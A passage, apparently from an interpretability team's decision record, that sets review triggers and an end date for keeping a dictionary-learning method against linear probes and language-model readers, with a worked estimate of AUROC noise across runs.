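| Check before use | Try each latent on 50 texts of the kind we want to examine. |
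| Trigger for a second look | A new dictionary design comes within 0.01 of the linear probe on our test, averaged over five runs, or finds a serious problem in an audit that simpler methods missed. We then spend two weeks on it. |
| End date | In 12 months, compare the dictionary with a language model that reads the same datasets. Drop the dictionary if it no longer saves more time than it costs. |

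The remaining use saves 24 days a year and takes 12, so it is worth keeping for now. If a language model could save two of the three days on each dataset, the dictionary would save only eight more days a year, and the team should drop it. Without an end date, the team might go on spending that time for years because nobody thought to check.

The numerical trigger works only if the AUROC is stable enough across training runs. If its standard deviation across runs is 0.005, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of $0.005 \times \sqrt{2/5}$, or about 0.003. The team could then easily distinguish a gap of 0.01 from the present gap of 0.04.

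This trigger still covers only the task on which dictionaries already underperformed. A new design could be much better at discovery and never set it off, so the record has a second trigger based on audits. The second trigger is harder to apply because people will disagree about which problems are serious and how hard anyone tried the simpler methods. The team could reduce the disagreement by choosing someone outside the project to decide.
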